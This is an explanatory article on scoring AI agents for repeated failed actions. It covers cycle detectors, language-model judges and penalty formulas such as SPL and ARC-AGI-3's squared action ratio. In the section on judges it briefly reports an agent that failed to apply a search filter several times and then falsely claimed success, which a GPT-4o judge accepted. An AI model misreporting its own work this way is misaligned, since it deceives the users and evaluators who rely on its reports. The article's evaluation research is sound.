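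Combining two kinds of evidence can reduce false alarms. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) built a stock-market assistant and labelled 1,575 of its runs by hand. They distinguished productive cycles, in which each repetition makes progress, from bad ones, and found bad cycles in 57 runs. They then tested four detectors for precision, the share of flagged runs that contain a bad cycle, and recall, the share of runs with bad cycles that are flagged.

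| What the detector looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent links between operations | 5% | 44% |
| Repeated sequences of operations | 30% | 88% |
| Similar outputs | 16% | 91% |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 62% | 86% |

Checking only for similar outputs produced 267 false alarms, mainly because tables of daily share prices look much alike even for different companies. The combined detector produced far fewer, but more than a third of the runs it flagged were fine. Its 98% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 96% that a detector would get by never flagging anything. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the detector would probably do worse on new ones.

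*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) rebuilt this kind of detector and tested whether it could identify failed runs in a different collection. The test used AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined version reached 0.67. Since an agent can fail without repeating itself, this score doesn't measure how well the detector finds cycles. The part that compares text did better than the part that counts repeated calls (0.66 against 0.57), because agents that give up tend to write similar things at each step. A penalty for similar text could therefore lower the scores of agents that give up as well as those that repeat themselves.

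### Language models as judges

A language model can read the whole record in context, so it may recognise both a reworded search and a legitimate series of edits. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *AgentRewardBench*. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and judged, among other things, whether the agent had looped without getting closer to its goal. Several models then answered the same question using the agent's actions and reasoning and a text description of the final page.

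| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 46.4% |

The best judges found nearly all the runs the experts had marked, but about one in five or six of the runs the judges flagged was a false alarm. These 2025 results are for models that are now old, and newer ones may do better.

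A judge's input can matter as much as the choice of model. When GPT-4o mini saw only the actions and reasoning, it had a recall of 59.1% and a precision of 78.1%. When it also saw a screenshot of the final page, its recall fell to 18.5% and its precision rose to 92.3%. The screenshot may have drawn the model's attention away from the repetition because it shows only where the agent ended up.

An agent's own account can also mislead a judge. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed each time, and then claimed it had succeeded. The judge, GPT-4o, accepted the claim and marked the task as successful.

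These figures are of limited use for writing a scoring rule. Each answer is a yes or no for a whole run, so it doesn't show how many steps a step-level penalty should count. The experts' question also covers any loop without progress, including repeats of actions that worked the first time. Lù and colleagues measured how often two experts agreed only for task success (89.3%). Without a similar figure for repetition, we can't tell how many of the judges' apparent errors are cases on which people would also disagree.

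A newer study shows why recall alone can make a judge look better than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model detected them. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the model was given only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. It couldn't have detected them, because its input was identical to the input from the clean runs, many of which it also flagged.

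Mohammadi therefore measures how much more often a judge flags runs with faults than the same runs without them. For those four types the difference was zero. When the same model was told to check each step, it flagged every one of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. This suggests that evaluators should give a judge the steps and ask about them one by one. But the faults were simple and the support desk was artificial, so the result doesn't show that the judge would do as well on repeated failed actions in real software.

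### Repeats that should not be charged

Some repeats look like repeated failed actions but are the right thing to do. The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of repeat | Example | How to avoid charging it |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | The agent checks every minute whether an export has finished | Exempt status checks for as long as the job could reasonably take |
| Transient error | A server times out, and the same request works on the second try | Allow a few retries after a timeout, but none after "file not found" |
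| Slow screen | A dialogue appears a second after the screenshot | Wait for the screen to settle before recording the result |
| Random outcome | A lock in a game opens on one try in three | Exempt the action up to a set number of tries |
| Re-reading after a change | The agent runs a test again after editing a file | Compare the state as well as the observation |

The exemptions need limits, or an agent could check a crashed export indefinitely without penalty. For random outcomes, the evaluator can set a reasonable limit from the odds. If each try has a one-in-three chance of opening a lock, the probability of ten failures in a row is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. After that many failures, the agent should suspect that the lock is broken.

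Repeats can also come from the evaluator's software. Many agents can't keep a long run in memory, so the software replaces older steps with a summary. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. Chen and colleagues also took 300 summarised histories and deleted the record of the agent's last completed call. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. It's fair to penalize these repeats if the summaries are part of the product under test, but if the evaluator added them to save money, the penalty partly measures the evaluator's choice.

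Software can also hide repetition. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refuses a repeated call and returns the earlier result. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without it. A detector that reads only executed calls would miss these attempts and make the agent look better than it is.

### Auditing a detector

Before a detector affects a score, the evaluator should compare its output with human labels on a sample of runs. At least two people should label each run without seeing that output, so that the evaluator can also measure how often they agree. They need a written definition that covers the exceptions above. Otherwise, one person may count polling as repetition while another doesn't.

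A simple random sample is often inefficient because repeats can be rare. Bad cycles occurred in only 3.6% of the stock-market runs, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four such runs. Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately works better. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 1,000 runs. The labellers read 40 of the flagged runs and find repeated failed actions in 30, which gives a precision of 75%. They also read 200 of the 920 unflagged runs and find 4 that the detector missed.

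To estimate recall, the evaluator has to scale both results up to the full set. The 30 runs represent 60, and the 4 represent about 18, so recall is 60/78, or about 77%. Dividing 30 by 34 would give 88%, which is too high because the labellers read half of the flagged runs but only about a fifth of the others. The 77% estimate is uncertain because four missed runs in 200 could plausibly mean anywhere from 5 to 46 in the full set, which puts recall between about 56% and 92%.

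The evaluator should set thresholds on one group of labelled runs and measure errors on another. If the penalty applies to each repeated step, the labellers have to mark individual steps, because a detector may correctly find repetition in a run but count six repeated steps where people count two. At 0.05 per step, this would lower the agent's score by an extra 0.20.

Artificial repeats are also useful for testing the detector. If a click had no effect, the evaluator can copy it and its screenshot several times into the record of a clean run, and check that the detector flags the copies but not the original. The evaluator can then reword the copied actions, move the clicks by a few pixels or insert a harmless scroll between them, and see at what point the detector stops flagging them.

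Detector errors matter most when they affect some agents more than others. If a detector wrongly flags two polling steps per run for one agent and none for another, a penalty of 0.05 per step puts the first agent 0.10 behind because of the detector alone. Evaluators should measure precision and recall separately for each agent. If the error rates differ enough to change the ranking, they should report the number of repeats next to the score and deduct nothing until the detector is fixed.

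## Choosing a penalty formula

Once a detector counts repeats reliably, the evaluator has to decide how many points to deduct for them. The easiest way to compare formulas is to score the same runs with each one. The five runs below are invented. People usually need 10 steps for the task, and the evaluator stops any run that reaches 50. The 20-step success includes 8 repeated failed actions, and the other runs include none.

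| Formula | Success in 10 | Success in 20 (8 repeats) | Success in 50 | Failure after 50 | Failure after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 off per step | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 off per repeated failed action | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference steps ÷ agent's steps, successes only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| The same ratio, squared | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
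| Area under the success curve (*TIDE*) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Success first, steps break ties | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | joint 4th | joint 4th |

No formula ranks any run above the 10-step success. Scores vary most for the 50-step success, from 0.01 to 1.00, so choosing a formula largely means deciding how much credit to give a slow success.

### Deducting points per step or per repeat

A penalty of 0.01 per step implies that a completed task is worth 100 steps. A company can check that rate against its own costs. If a step costs $0.02 and a completed expense claim saves $2, the rate is right. This formula fits when every step costs about the same and must be paid for even if the agent fails.

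The formula deducts the same amount for opening a help page as for clicking a dead button, so the score doesn't show why the agent took each step. It also treats long tasks unfairly. If a task takes people 120 steps and an agent completes it in 120, the agent scores −0.20, which is worse than the zero it would get for never starting. A single rate therefore only works when the tasks have similar lengths. This is also the only formula in the table that gives the two failed runs different scores, and the agent that stopped after 5 steps gets the higher one.

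Penalizing only repeated failed actions lets the agent explore without losing points. The 50-step success gets full marks although it took five times as many steps as a person, while the 20-step success drops to 0.60. That ranking makes sense if failed repeats do damage that other steps don't, such as locking an account, or if a developer wants to know whether a new loop breaker works, but it makes little sense if the user is simply waiting for the agent to finish. The penalty also needs a cap, because at 0.05 per repeat, 21 repeats give a successful run a negative score, which is lower than the score for a run in which the agent did nothing.

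An evaluator can use repeats' share of all steps instead of their number. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark of small simulated workflows, reports the share of an agent's actions that were invalid or repeated without changing anything. For the 20-step success, that share would be 8/20, or 40%. The benchmark leaves the share undefined for failed runs, because an agent that stops early can have a deceptively low one. Even in a successful run, an agent can lower its share by adding useless steps that aren't repeats. If it added 20, the same 8 repeats would make up only 20% of the run. A share should therefore always appear next to the total number of steps.

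### Dividing the reference by the steps taken

The ratio in the fourth row of the table comes from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, reported the recommendations of a working group that wanted one main measure for robots finding their way through buildings. They called it Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL. It is the average, over all test runs, of

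$$S_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. The minimum keeps any run from scoring above 1. To succeed, the robot also has to signal that it has finished, so it gets no credit for passing the goal by accident.

The original measure counts only distance, so a robot can pause or turn on the spot without penalty, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out. By the same logic, a robot that keeps driving into a wall without moving would not be penalised either. Evaluators of computer-use agents count steps instead of metres, so every click on an unresponsive button lowers the score.

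The ratio falls quickly at first and then flattens out. With a reference of 10 steps, the first ten extra steps lower the score by 0.50, and the next thirty lower it by only 0.30 in total. The ratio therefore rewards agents that stay close to the reference but hardly distinguishes between slow ones. A success in 60 steps would score 0.17, compared with 0.20 for a success in 50.

Squaring the ratio makes the early drop steeper, so the first ten extra steps lower the score by 0.75. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares the ratio of human to agent actions in its game levels. Under this rule, an agent that completes every task in twice the reference number of steps scores 0.25, the same as an agent that completes a quarter of the tasks in the reference number of steps and fails the rest. Squaring suits a test of how efficiently an agent works out something unfamiliar, but it is the wrong choice for an evaluator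 who wouldn't call those two agents equally good.

Even without squaring, very different agents can get the same score. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a robot that succeeds half the time by the best route has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. They call the measure stringent, and expected 0.5 to be a good result in complex buildings new to the robot. They suggest calibrating SPL by measuring people's scores on the same test, and reporting other figures with it, such as the distribution of the ratio and the final distance from the goal.

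Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MemU-Bench*, use the ratio for a purpose it fits well. Their 118 phone tasks have vague instructions, such as changing "the meeting time", and the agent is supposed to remember the details from the user's earlier activity. An agent without that memory can still succeed by searching one app after another. Success alone therefore doesn't show that the agent remembered anything, but a success in about as many steps as a person needs is better evidence. These are the results for two models that received no user history:

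| Model | Success rate | Efficiency on successes | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4% | 0.65 | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 0.80 | 14.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the higher efficiency, which is the average ratio over successful runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher SPL because it completed 30 tasks to Claude's 21. Apart from rounding, SPL is the success rate multiplied by the efficiency, so it adds no information to those two columns. It does impose a trade-off between them, since halving either one halves the score. Liu and colleagues ran each model only once, so the SPL gap of about two points is weak evidence for either ranking.

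Efficiency on successes can mislead when reported alone. *M-Plan* (2026) notes that an agent may have a low average step count because it succeeds only on easy tasks. The paper therefore divides the average number of steps per success by the success rate. In the five-run example, the three successes average 26.7 steps, and dividing by the success rate of 0.6 gives 44.4. In effect, this treats each failed run as if it had taken as many steps as the average success.

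The result also depends on which step count is the numerator. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, divides the agent's steps by the reference and averages over successes. The three successes then have ratios of 1, 2 and 5, which average 2.67, and the 50-step run contributes most of the total. Dividing the reference by the agent's steps gives 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.57, equivalent to only about 1.8 times the reference. The study found that OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as people on the tasks it completed. Other agents took about as many steps as people, but they were prone to getting stuck in dead ends, and their ratios covered only the tasks on which they didn't get stuck.

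*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan et al., 2020) lists several faults of SPL that carry over to computer tasks. One is that SPL penalizes the same number of wasted steps more heavily in short tasks than in long ones. Five wasted steps reduce the score to 0.50 on a 5-step task but only to 0.91 on a 50-step task, so SPL scores aren't comparable between benchmarks with different task lengths.

Another fault is that small differences at the end of a run can cause large differences in the score. If an agent always has an efficiency of 0.9 but omits the last click half the time, its runs score either 0.9 or 0. The average over 100 runs would have a standard error of about 0.045, even though the agent does almost the same thing every time.

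Evaluators who don't know how many steps a task should take sometimes leave out the reference. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, divides the credit earned on each task by the number of steps and averages the results. For the five runs, the resulting scores are a tenth of the SPL scores, so the ranking stays the same. But on a benchmark with tasks of different lengths, a perfect 5-step run scores 0.20 and a perfect 100-step run scores 0.01, so the short tasks largely determine the average. The formula can also reward stopping early with partial credit. An agent that earns 40% of the credit in 10 steps and stops scores 0.04, twice as much as an agent that earns full credit in 50 steps.

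SPL also gives every failure a zero. Batra and colleagues compare a robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the goal area with one that never moves, and both score 0. *DetourBench* separates such cases by calculating the smallest number of further actions that would have completed the task. It then reports two figures:

$$\text{progress} = 1 - \frac{R}{L}, \qquad \text{detour} = \frac{C + R - L}{L}$$

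where $L$ is the minimum number of actions for the whole task, $C$ is the number the agent took, and $R$ is the number still needed at the end. If the 5-step failure was halfway to the goal, it has a progress of 0.5 and a detour of 0, because none of its steps were wasted. If the 50-step failure still needed nine steps, it has a progress of 0.1 and a detour of 4.9. An agent that does nothing also has a detour of 0, so the detour is only meaningful next to progress and success.

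These figures require a complete map of the environment, which few evaluators of desktop or web agents have. Where a map exists, they can show differences in efficiency between models that succeed equally often. Five models attempted 25 *DetourBench* workflows three times each, and every attempt succeeded on eight of them. On those eight, the average ratio of minimum to actual actions still differed between models by 0.07 to 0.19, several times the variation between repeated attempts by the same model.

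### The area under the success curve

*TIDE* takes a different approach and asks what share of tasks an agent has solved by each step. If $P_t$ is the share solved within $t$ steps, and $T$ is the last step that counts, its Area Under Variation (AUV) is

$$\text{AUV} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{T-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_T}{T}$$

For a single run that succeeds at step $n$, the share is 0 before that step and 1 from then on. Step $T$ counts half and the earlier steps count fully, so the run scores

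$$\frac{T-n+0.5}{T}$$

With a limit of 50 steps, a success in 10 scores 40.5/50, or 0.81. A success in 20 scores 0.61, and a success in 50 scores 0.01.

For successful runs, the area works like a fixed charge per step, with each extra step lowering the score by 1/50, or 0.02 points. Unlike the flat charge in the table, it gives failed runs zero regardless of their length. It therefore doesn't reward an agent for failing quickly, but it also doesn't show how many steps the agent wasted before it failed. A success just before the limit scores almost zero, which is hard to justify if a user would be happy with the result after 50 steps.

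The measure can separate agents with the same success rate. On AlfWorld's household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of 140 tasks, but their areas were 59.0 and 62.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. *TIDE* counted 60 steps in this environment, so the formula implies that DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged about 16.6 steps per solved task and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13.7. The 3.9-point difference is therefore roughly three steps per solved task, which is easier to understand than the areas.

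Two models can also have the same area despite very different success rates. On the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.7% and GLM-4-32B solved 37.9%, but both had an area of 29.0. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b needed about 26 steps per solved task and GLM-4-32B about 15, so 71 slower successes produced the same area as 53 faster ones. Someone who cares mainly about completed tasks would prefer gpt-oss-120b.

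No agent can get a perfect score of 1 on tasks that take several steps. In the five-run example, an agent that matched the reference every time would get 0.81. *TIDE* suggests comparing an agent's area with the best that leading models achieve, but that benchmark changes whenever a better model appears. The area fits best when a user is about equally likely to stop waiting at any point before the limit. It is then roughly the chance that the agent finishes before the user gives up.

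### Success first, waste second

Programming contests avoid the trade-off between success and waste by ranking on success first. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks teams in its World Finals by the number of problems they solve, and breaks ties in favor of the team with less total time. Each solved problem adds the time from the start of the contest to the first accepted program, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected program. Unsolved problems add no time.

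A team that solves a problem after 100 minutes and two rejected programs therefore has 140 minutes added to its total. If it submits six wrong programs and never solves the problem, they add nothing. The penalty thus gives a team no reason to avoid a hard problem, though the time it spends there is lost to other problems. The rules also exempt programs rejected because they don't compile. An agent evaluation could similarly exempt malformed tool calls, so that formatting errors don't count as waste.

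This rule suits rankings of agent capability in which nobody would accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for fewer steps, because it rewards efficiency without letting it outweigh even one success. But it can hide a lot of waste. An agent that completes 61 of 100 tasks in 50 steps each ranks above one that completes 60 in 10 steps each, although the extra success could easily be due to chance.

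Treating small differences in success rate as ties, and breaking those ties by step count, can produce a circular ranking. For example, three agents might have success rates of 62%, 60% and 58%, with the less successful agents using fewer steps. If differences of up to three points count as ties, the 60% agent beats the 62% agent on steps, and the 58% agent beats the 60% agent on steps. But the 62% agent beats the 58% agent on success, so none of the three comes first. Evaluators can avoid this by sorting agents into fixed bands, such as 55–59% and 60–64%, although two agents just either side of a boundary are then treated differently.

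Exact ties occur on small benchmarks. Four of the configurations that Aggarwal and colleagues tested on 50 tasks had the same top score, and breaking the tie by step count would have put GPT-6 Astra first. When two agents tie but solve different tasks, the evaluator should compare their steps only on the tasks that both solved. Otherwise, the agent that solved easier tasks has an advantage.

### Matching a prescribed sequence

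Some evaluators define efficiency as following a particular sequence of actions, so a small difference in method can count as a complete failure. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 178 tasks that require calls to software tools. The researchers edited the tasks by hand so that each had one official solution.

The benchmark has two main scores. The Task Finish Score gives credit if the agent makes the same calls as the official solution, in any order. The Task Efficiency Finish Score also requires the agent to make them in the same arrangement, one after another or in parallel. Both scores weight tasks with more calls more heavily.

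An agent asked for the weather in two cities can look up both at once or one after the other. Either way, it makes two calls and gets the same answer. But if the official solution makes the calls in parallel, an agent that makes them one at a time gets no efficiency credit. On everyday tasks with two parallel calls, GPT-5 had a finish score of 73.75 and an efficiency score of 0.00. OpenAI's o3 had scores of 85.00 and 0.00.

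Calling the tools one at a time is slower, which may matter to a user. But scoring the slower route zero gives it no more credit than failing the task, while a measure of time could show how much longer it took. *MCPAgentBench* does report points per minute, but it calculates the points from the efficiency score, so the slower route still earns none.

Making calls in parallel when the official solution makes them one after another can be a more serious error than the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did this, and its score on everyday tasks of this type fell from 86.25 to 51.25. If the second call needs the result of the first, making both at once may be a mistake. The finish score can miss this because, for some tools, the benchmark compares only the tool's name and not the values the agent sent. The drop alone doesn't show how many of those runs were wrong and how many were valid but different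 from the official solution.

Requiring a prescribed sequence of steps is also a poor way to detect repetition. In the five-run example, the 20-step and 50-step successes would get no credit because they contain extra steps, even if the extra steps in the 50-step run were all useful exploration. The 10-step success could also score zero if it reached the goal by another route. When order is part of the task, such as getting approval before making a payment, the evaluator should check directly that approval came first and leave the other steps unconstrained.

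Several newer methods allow more than one route. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores coding agents, merges two or more successful runs of the same task into a branching map of accepted routes. It excludes the run it is scoring from the map, so that no run serves as its own reference. The map can still miss a new but valid route.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instead tells a language-model judge to look for an actual defect, such as a missing prerequisite, and not to count a departure from the reference as an error. Human reviewers identified 54 valid alternatives to the reference solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them on 92.6%. This agreement is encouraging, but about four of the 54 valid plans would still have received the wrong verdict.

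### When a loop also uses up the step limit

Repeated failed actions can lower an agent's score both through the penalty and by using up the steps it needs to finish. For example, a task might be worth 1 point, require 30 useful steps and have a limit of 50 steps, with a penalty of 0.05 per repeat. An agent that makes 15 repeats finishes at step 45 and scores 0.25. If it makes 25 repeats before it can finish, it reaches the limit after only 25 useful steps, earns nothing for the task and scores −1.25. The ten additional repeats lower its score by 1.50, but the penalty for them accounts for only 0.50 of that.

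Test software that stops agents for repeating themselves has the same effect, since a stopped agent has already failed the task. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* reports that about a fifth of its two web agents' actions were repeats.

The simplest solution is to apply the penalty only to successful runs, as SPL, the *TIDE* area and the contest rules do. With 25 repeats, the agent then loses only the 0.25 it would have kept with 15. The evaluator could also leave repeats out of the step count that triggers the limit, but would then need a separate cap on repeats to keep the agent from clicking forever.

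Exempting failed runs doesn't prevent a formula from penalizing the same repeats twice in a successful run. The 20-step success scores 0.50 under the ratio. Without its 8 repeats, it would have taken 12 steps and scored 0.83, so the ratio already deducts 0.33 for them. Subtracting another 0.05 for each repeat would lower the score to 0.10. An evaluator who wants to penalize repeats more heavily than the ratio does can avoid counting them twice by calculating the ratio from the other 12 steps, which gives 0.83 − 0.40, or 0.43.

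How often repetition makes an agent run out of steps depends on the test. *An Illusion of Progress?* found that several web agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. In *DetourBench*, 95 of 99 failed runs used up the step limit, but only 7.6% of the steps in failed runs were repeated or invalid. The limit was one and a half times the minimum number of steps, so a task that needed at least 12 steps allowed 18, of which about 1.4 would be repeated or invalid at that rate. The failed runs ended an average of three steps short of the goal. Removing the repeats would have rescued some, but most had probably spent too many steps on other things, such as opening records that only looked relevant.

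An evaluator can measure this directly by resuming each run that reached the limit and giving it as many extra steps as it used on repeats. If many of the resumed runs succeed, the limit already penalized repetition heavily, and a further deduction on failed runs would penalize it twice. If few succeed, the agents mostly failed for other reasons.

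## Setting the reference, the step limit and the cost of restarts

A ratio of human steps to agent steps needs a reference step count, and every run needs a step limit. The evaluator must also decide how restarts affect the count. *ARC-AGI-3* is a useful case because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has published its scoring rule, its reasons and much of its human data, and has revised the rule once.

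### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The benchmark consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing a few keys or clicking cells. Each game has several levels, which the player must complete in order. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

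The Foundation counts an action whenever the player sends a command that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count. If a model sends a malformed structured reply, the official test software asks again, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, so a formatting error shouldn't count as an action. Some games have an undo command. Undoing a move changes the game, so a wrong move and its undo should count as two actions.

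Taken literally, this definition doesn't count pushing a piece against a wall as an action if the push leaves the game unchanged, so an agent could repeat it a hundred times without penalty. The Foundation almost certainly doesn't intend this, since it counts actions partly to penalise brute force. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), which describes an agent built for these games, counts every action the agent commits to the game. Anyone who copies the rule should say that actions without effect count too.

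For each completed level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $h$ is the human reference count and $a$ is the agent's count. An unfinished level scores 0. The game score is an average in which each level's number is its weight, and it can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. The benchmark score is the mean of the game scores.

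Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 43.1%. The completed levels account for 10 of the 15 units of weight, which caps the agent's score at 66.7%. The cap makes no difference here, but if the agent had needed only half the human count on all four levels, its average would be 76.7% and the cap would lower it to 66.7%. If the benchmark had only one other game and the agent scored 80% on it, the total would be 61.5%.

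The rule has no separate penalty for repeats, so their effect on the score depends on which level they happen on. If 20 of the 60 actions on level 3 were repeated failed actions, they lowered the game score by about 6 points. Twenty repeats on level 2 would have lowered it by 10 points, because that level is shorter.

The Foundation scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In a game called vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would hide waste on level 1. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a harness that lets them look back at earlier screens. GPT-5.6 Sol took 1,135 actions in a game called ls20, against a human reference of 776. Squaring the ratio of the totals would give 47%, but scoring each level separately gave 75%, so most of the waste must have fallen on a few levels.

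Later levels weigh more because random play occasionally completes the first one. The paper's formula assumes five levels, but the public games have between six and ten, so the weight is spread over more levels than in the example, and the first level holds between 1/21 and 1/55 of it.

The paper and the documentation cap level scores differently. The documentation squares the ratio and then caps the result at 1.15, while the paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it. At a ratio of 1.1, the documentation gives 1.15 and the paper gives 1.21. The paper's formula allows scores up to 1.32, although its text gives the maximum as 115%.

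This matters because a surplus on one level can make up for a weak performance on another. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4 of the invented game. It can then take up to 59 actions on level 5 and still score 100% overall under the documentation's rule, or up to 83 under the paper's formula. Han and colleagues say they used the official scorer, and they print the documentation's version, so the software probably uses that rule.

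### Whose steps set the reference

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, the Foundation raised the cap on level scores to 115% and changed the reference to the upper median of the people who completed the level, ranked by action count. With four or five finishers, that is the person in third place.

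ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one of two reasons against a demanding reference. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well the player continued. With a demanding reference, that single choice could largely determine the player's score.

The other reason is that, under the old cap, strong play on other levels could not make up for one weak level. Suppose a player easily beats the reference on four levels of the invented game but takes 25% more actions than the reference on level 3. The game score is 92.8% under the old cap. Under the new cap, the surplus from the other levels raises it to 100%.

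The Foundation puts the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. None of the four models in The Decoder's launch report moved that much between March and April. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, and GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. Both changes can only raise a score, so something else must also have changed to lower GPT 5.4's. The effect could be much larger for more capable agents. If the second-best player took 20 actions on a level and the median player took 30, the score of an agent that took 60 would rise from 11% to 25% on that level. Comparing scores from before and after the revision therefore requires rescoring the old runs.

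The new reference is no easier than the old one for some of the most heavily weighted levels, because when only two or three people finish a level, the upper median is still the second-best player. In ARC Prize's published data, only two people finished each of bp35 and sp80, and only three finished each of g50t, ka59 and su15. If the references come from these players, the last level of each of these five games still has its original, luck-sensitive reference.

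Critics object to how the Foundation defines human performance. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. It argues that the reference player scores 100% by definition, while the paper doesn't report how many people solve each game or what they score on average.

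The human data supports this objection. The Foundation claims that at least two people solved each game, which could be true even if most people failed. Across the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). In ft09, four of ten players finished all six levels and the rest finished between none and three. Because unfinished levels score zero, the ten could have averaged at most 46%, even if all four finishers had earned full marks. An AI score of 100% therefore means matching the median successful player, a higher standard than matching the average person.

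momom2 also argues that the score is close to a test of whether the agent matches the best human, and can't measure anything better. The first half is an exaggeration, especially since the revision. Taking 25% more actions than the reference still earns 64%. The Foundation wanted a steep drop because an unsquared ratio would give half credit for twice the human count, which it considers too generous.

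With the *VISTA* harness, Claude Opus 5 completed all 25 public games in 7,302 actions, compared with a human reference of 17,135, and scored 100.00. An agent that needed 50% more actions would get the same score, so Han and colleagues also report total actions. They warn that the models may have seen the public games in training.

A fair human reference also requires people and agents to have similar goals. The Foundation paid its players a fixed fee and $5 for each game they solved, so they had no financial reason to use fewer actions. In its prompt, the Foundation tells models only that the goal is to win. Han and colleagues told their agent to use "as few game actions as possible", and this instruction may account for part of the agent's lead over people.

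ARC Prize also says people and AI received identical information, but people see colours while the official software sends models a text grid of numbers. When Han and colleagues replaced the text with images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.32, compared with an official result of 13.33. They accessed the model through a different interface, so the images may not account for the whole gain. With the complete *VISTA* harness, text did about as well as images. Text may have lowered the score mainly because it takes up about 13 times as much of the model's limited memory as images do. Some repeated actions may therefore be due to the evaluator's choice of format, as with the summarised histories described earlier.

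The Foundation's reference has to include exploration because its benchmark tests how quickly a player learns. The Foundation also estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need, but doesn't score against that figure. An office benchmark might need a reference without exploration. An employee who files expense claims every month may need 6 steps in the portal, while a new one may need 12. The eight-step office run scores 0.75 against the experienced employee, but would score 1.00 against the new one, because scores are usually capped at 1. The experienced employee is the right reference if the agent would replace existing staff, and the new employee is right if the benchmark tests how well an agent handles unfamiliar software.

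### When the limit ends the whole game

Testing a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the Foundation stops an agent once its actions on a level reach five times the human count. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because the ratio is squared. An agent that finishes a level at exactly five times the human count earns 1/25 of the credit, or 4%, so an agent stopped there loses at most 4% of the credit for that level.

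Reaching the step limit seems to end the whole game. According to the paper, the agent "is terminated" at the limit, and Han and colleagues found that many runs under the official limits stopped there with their games unfinished. An agent can't reach level 3 without completing level 2, so in a five-level game, an agent stopped on level 2 also forfeits levels 3 to 5, which hold 80% of the weight.

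Suppose an agent matches the human action count on every level of the invented game except level 2, where it takes 101 actions instead of 20. It scores 87.2% without a cutoff, but only 6.7% with a cutoff at 100 actions, because it goes over the limit by one action.

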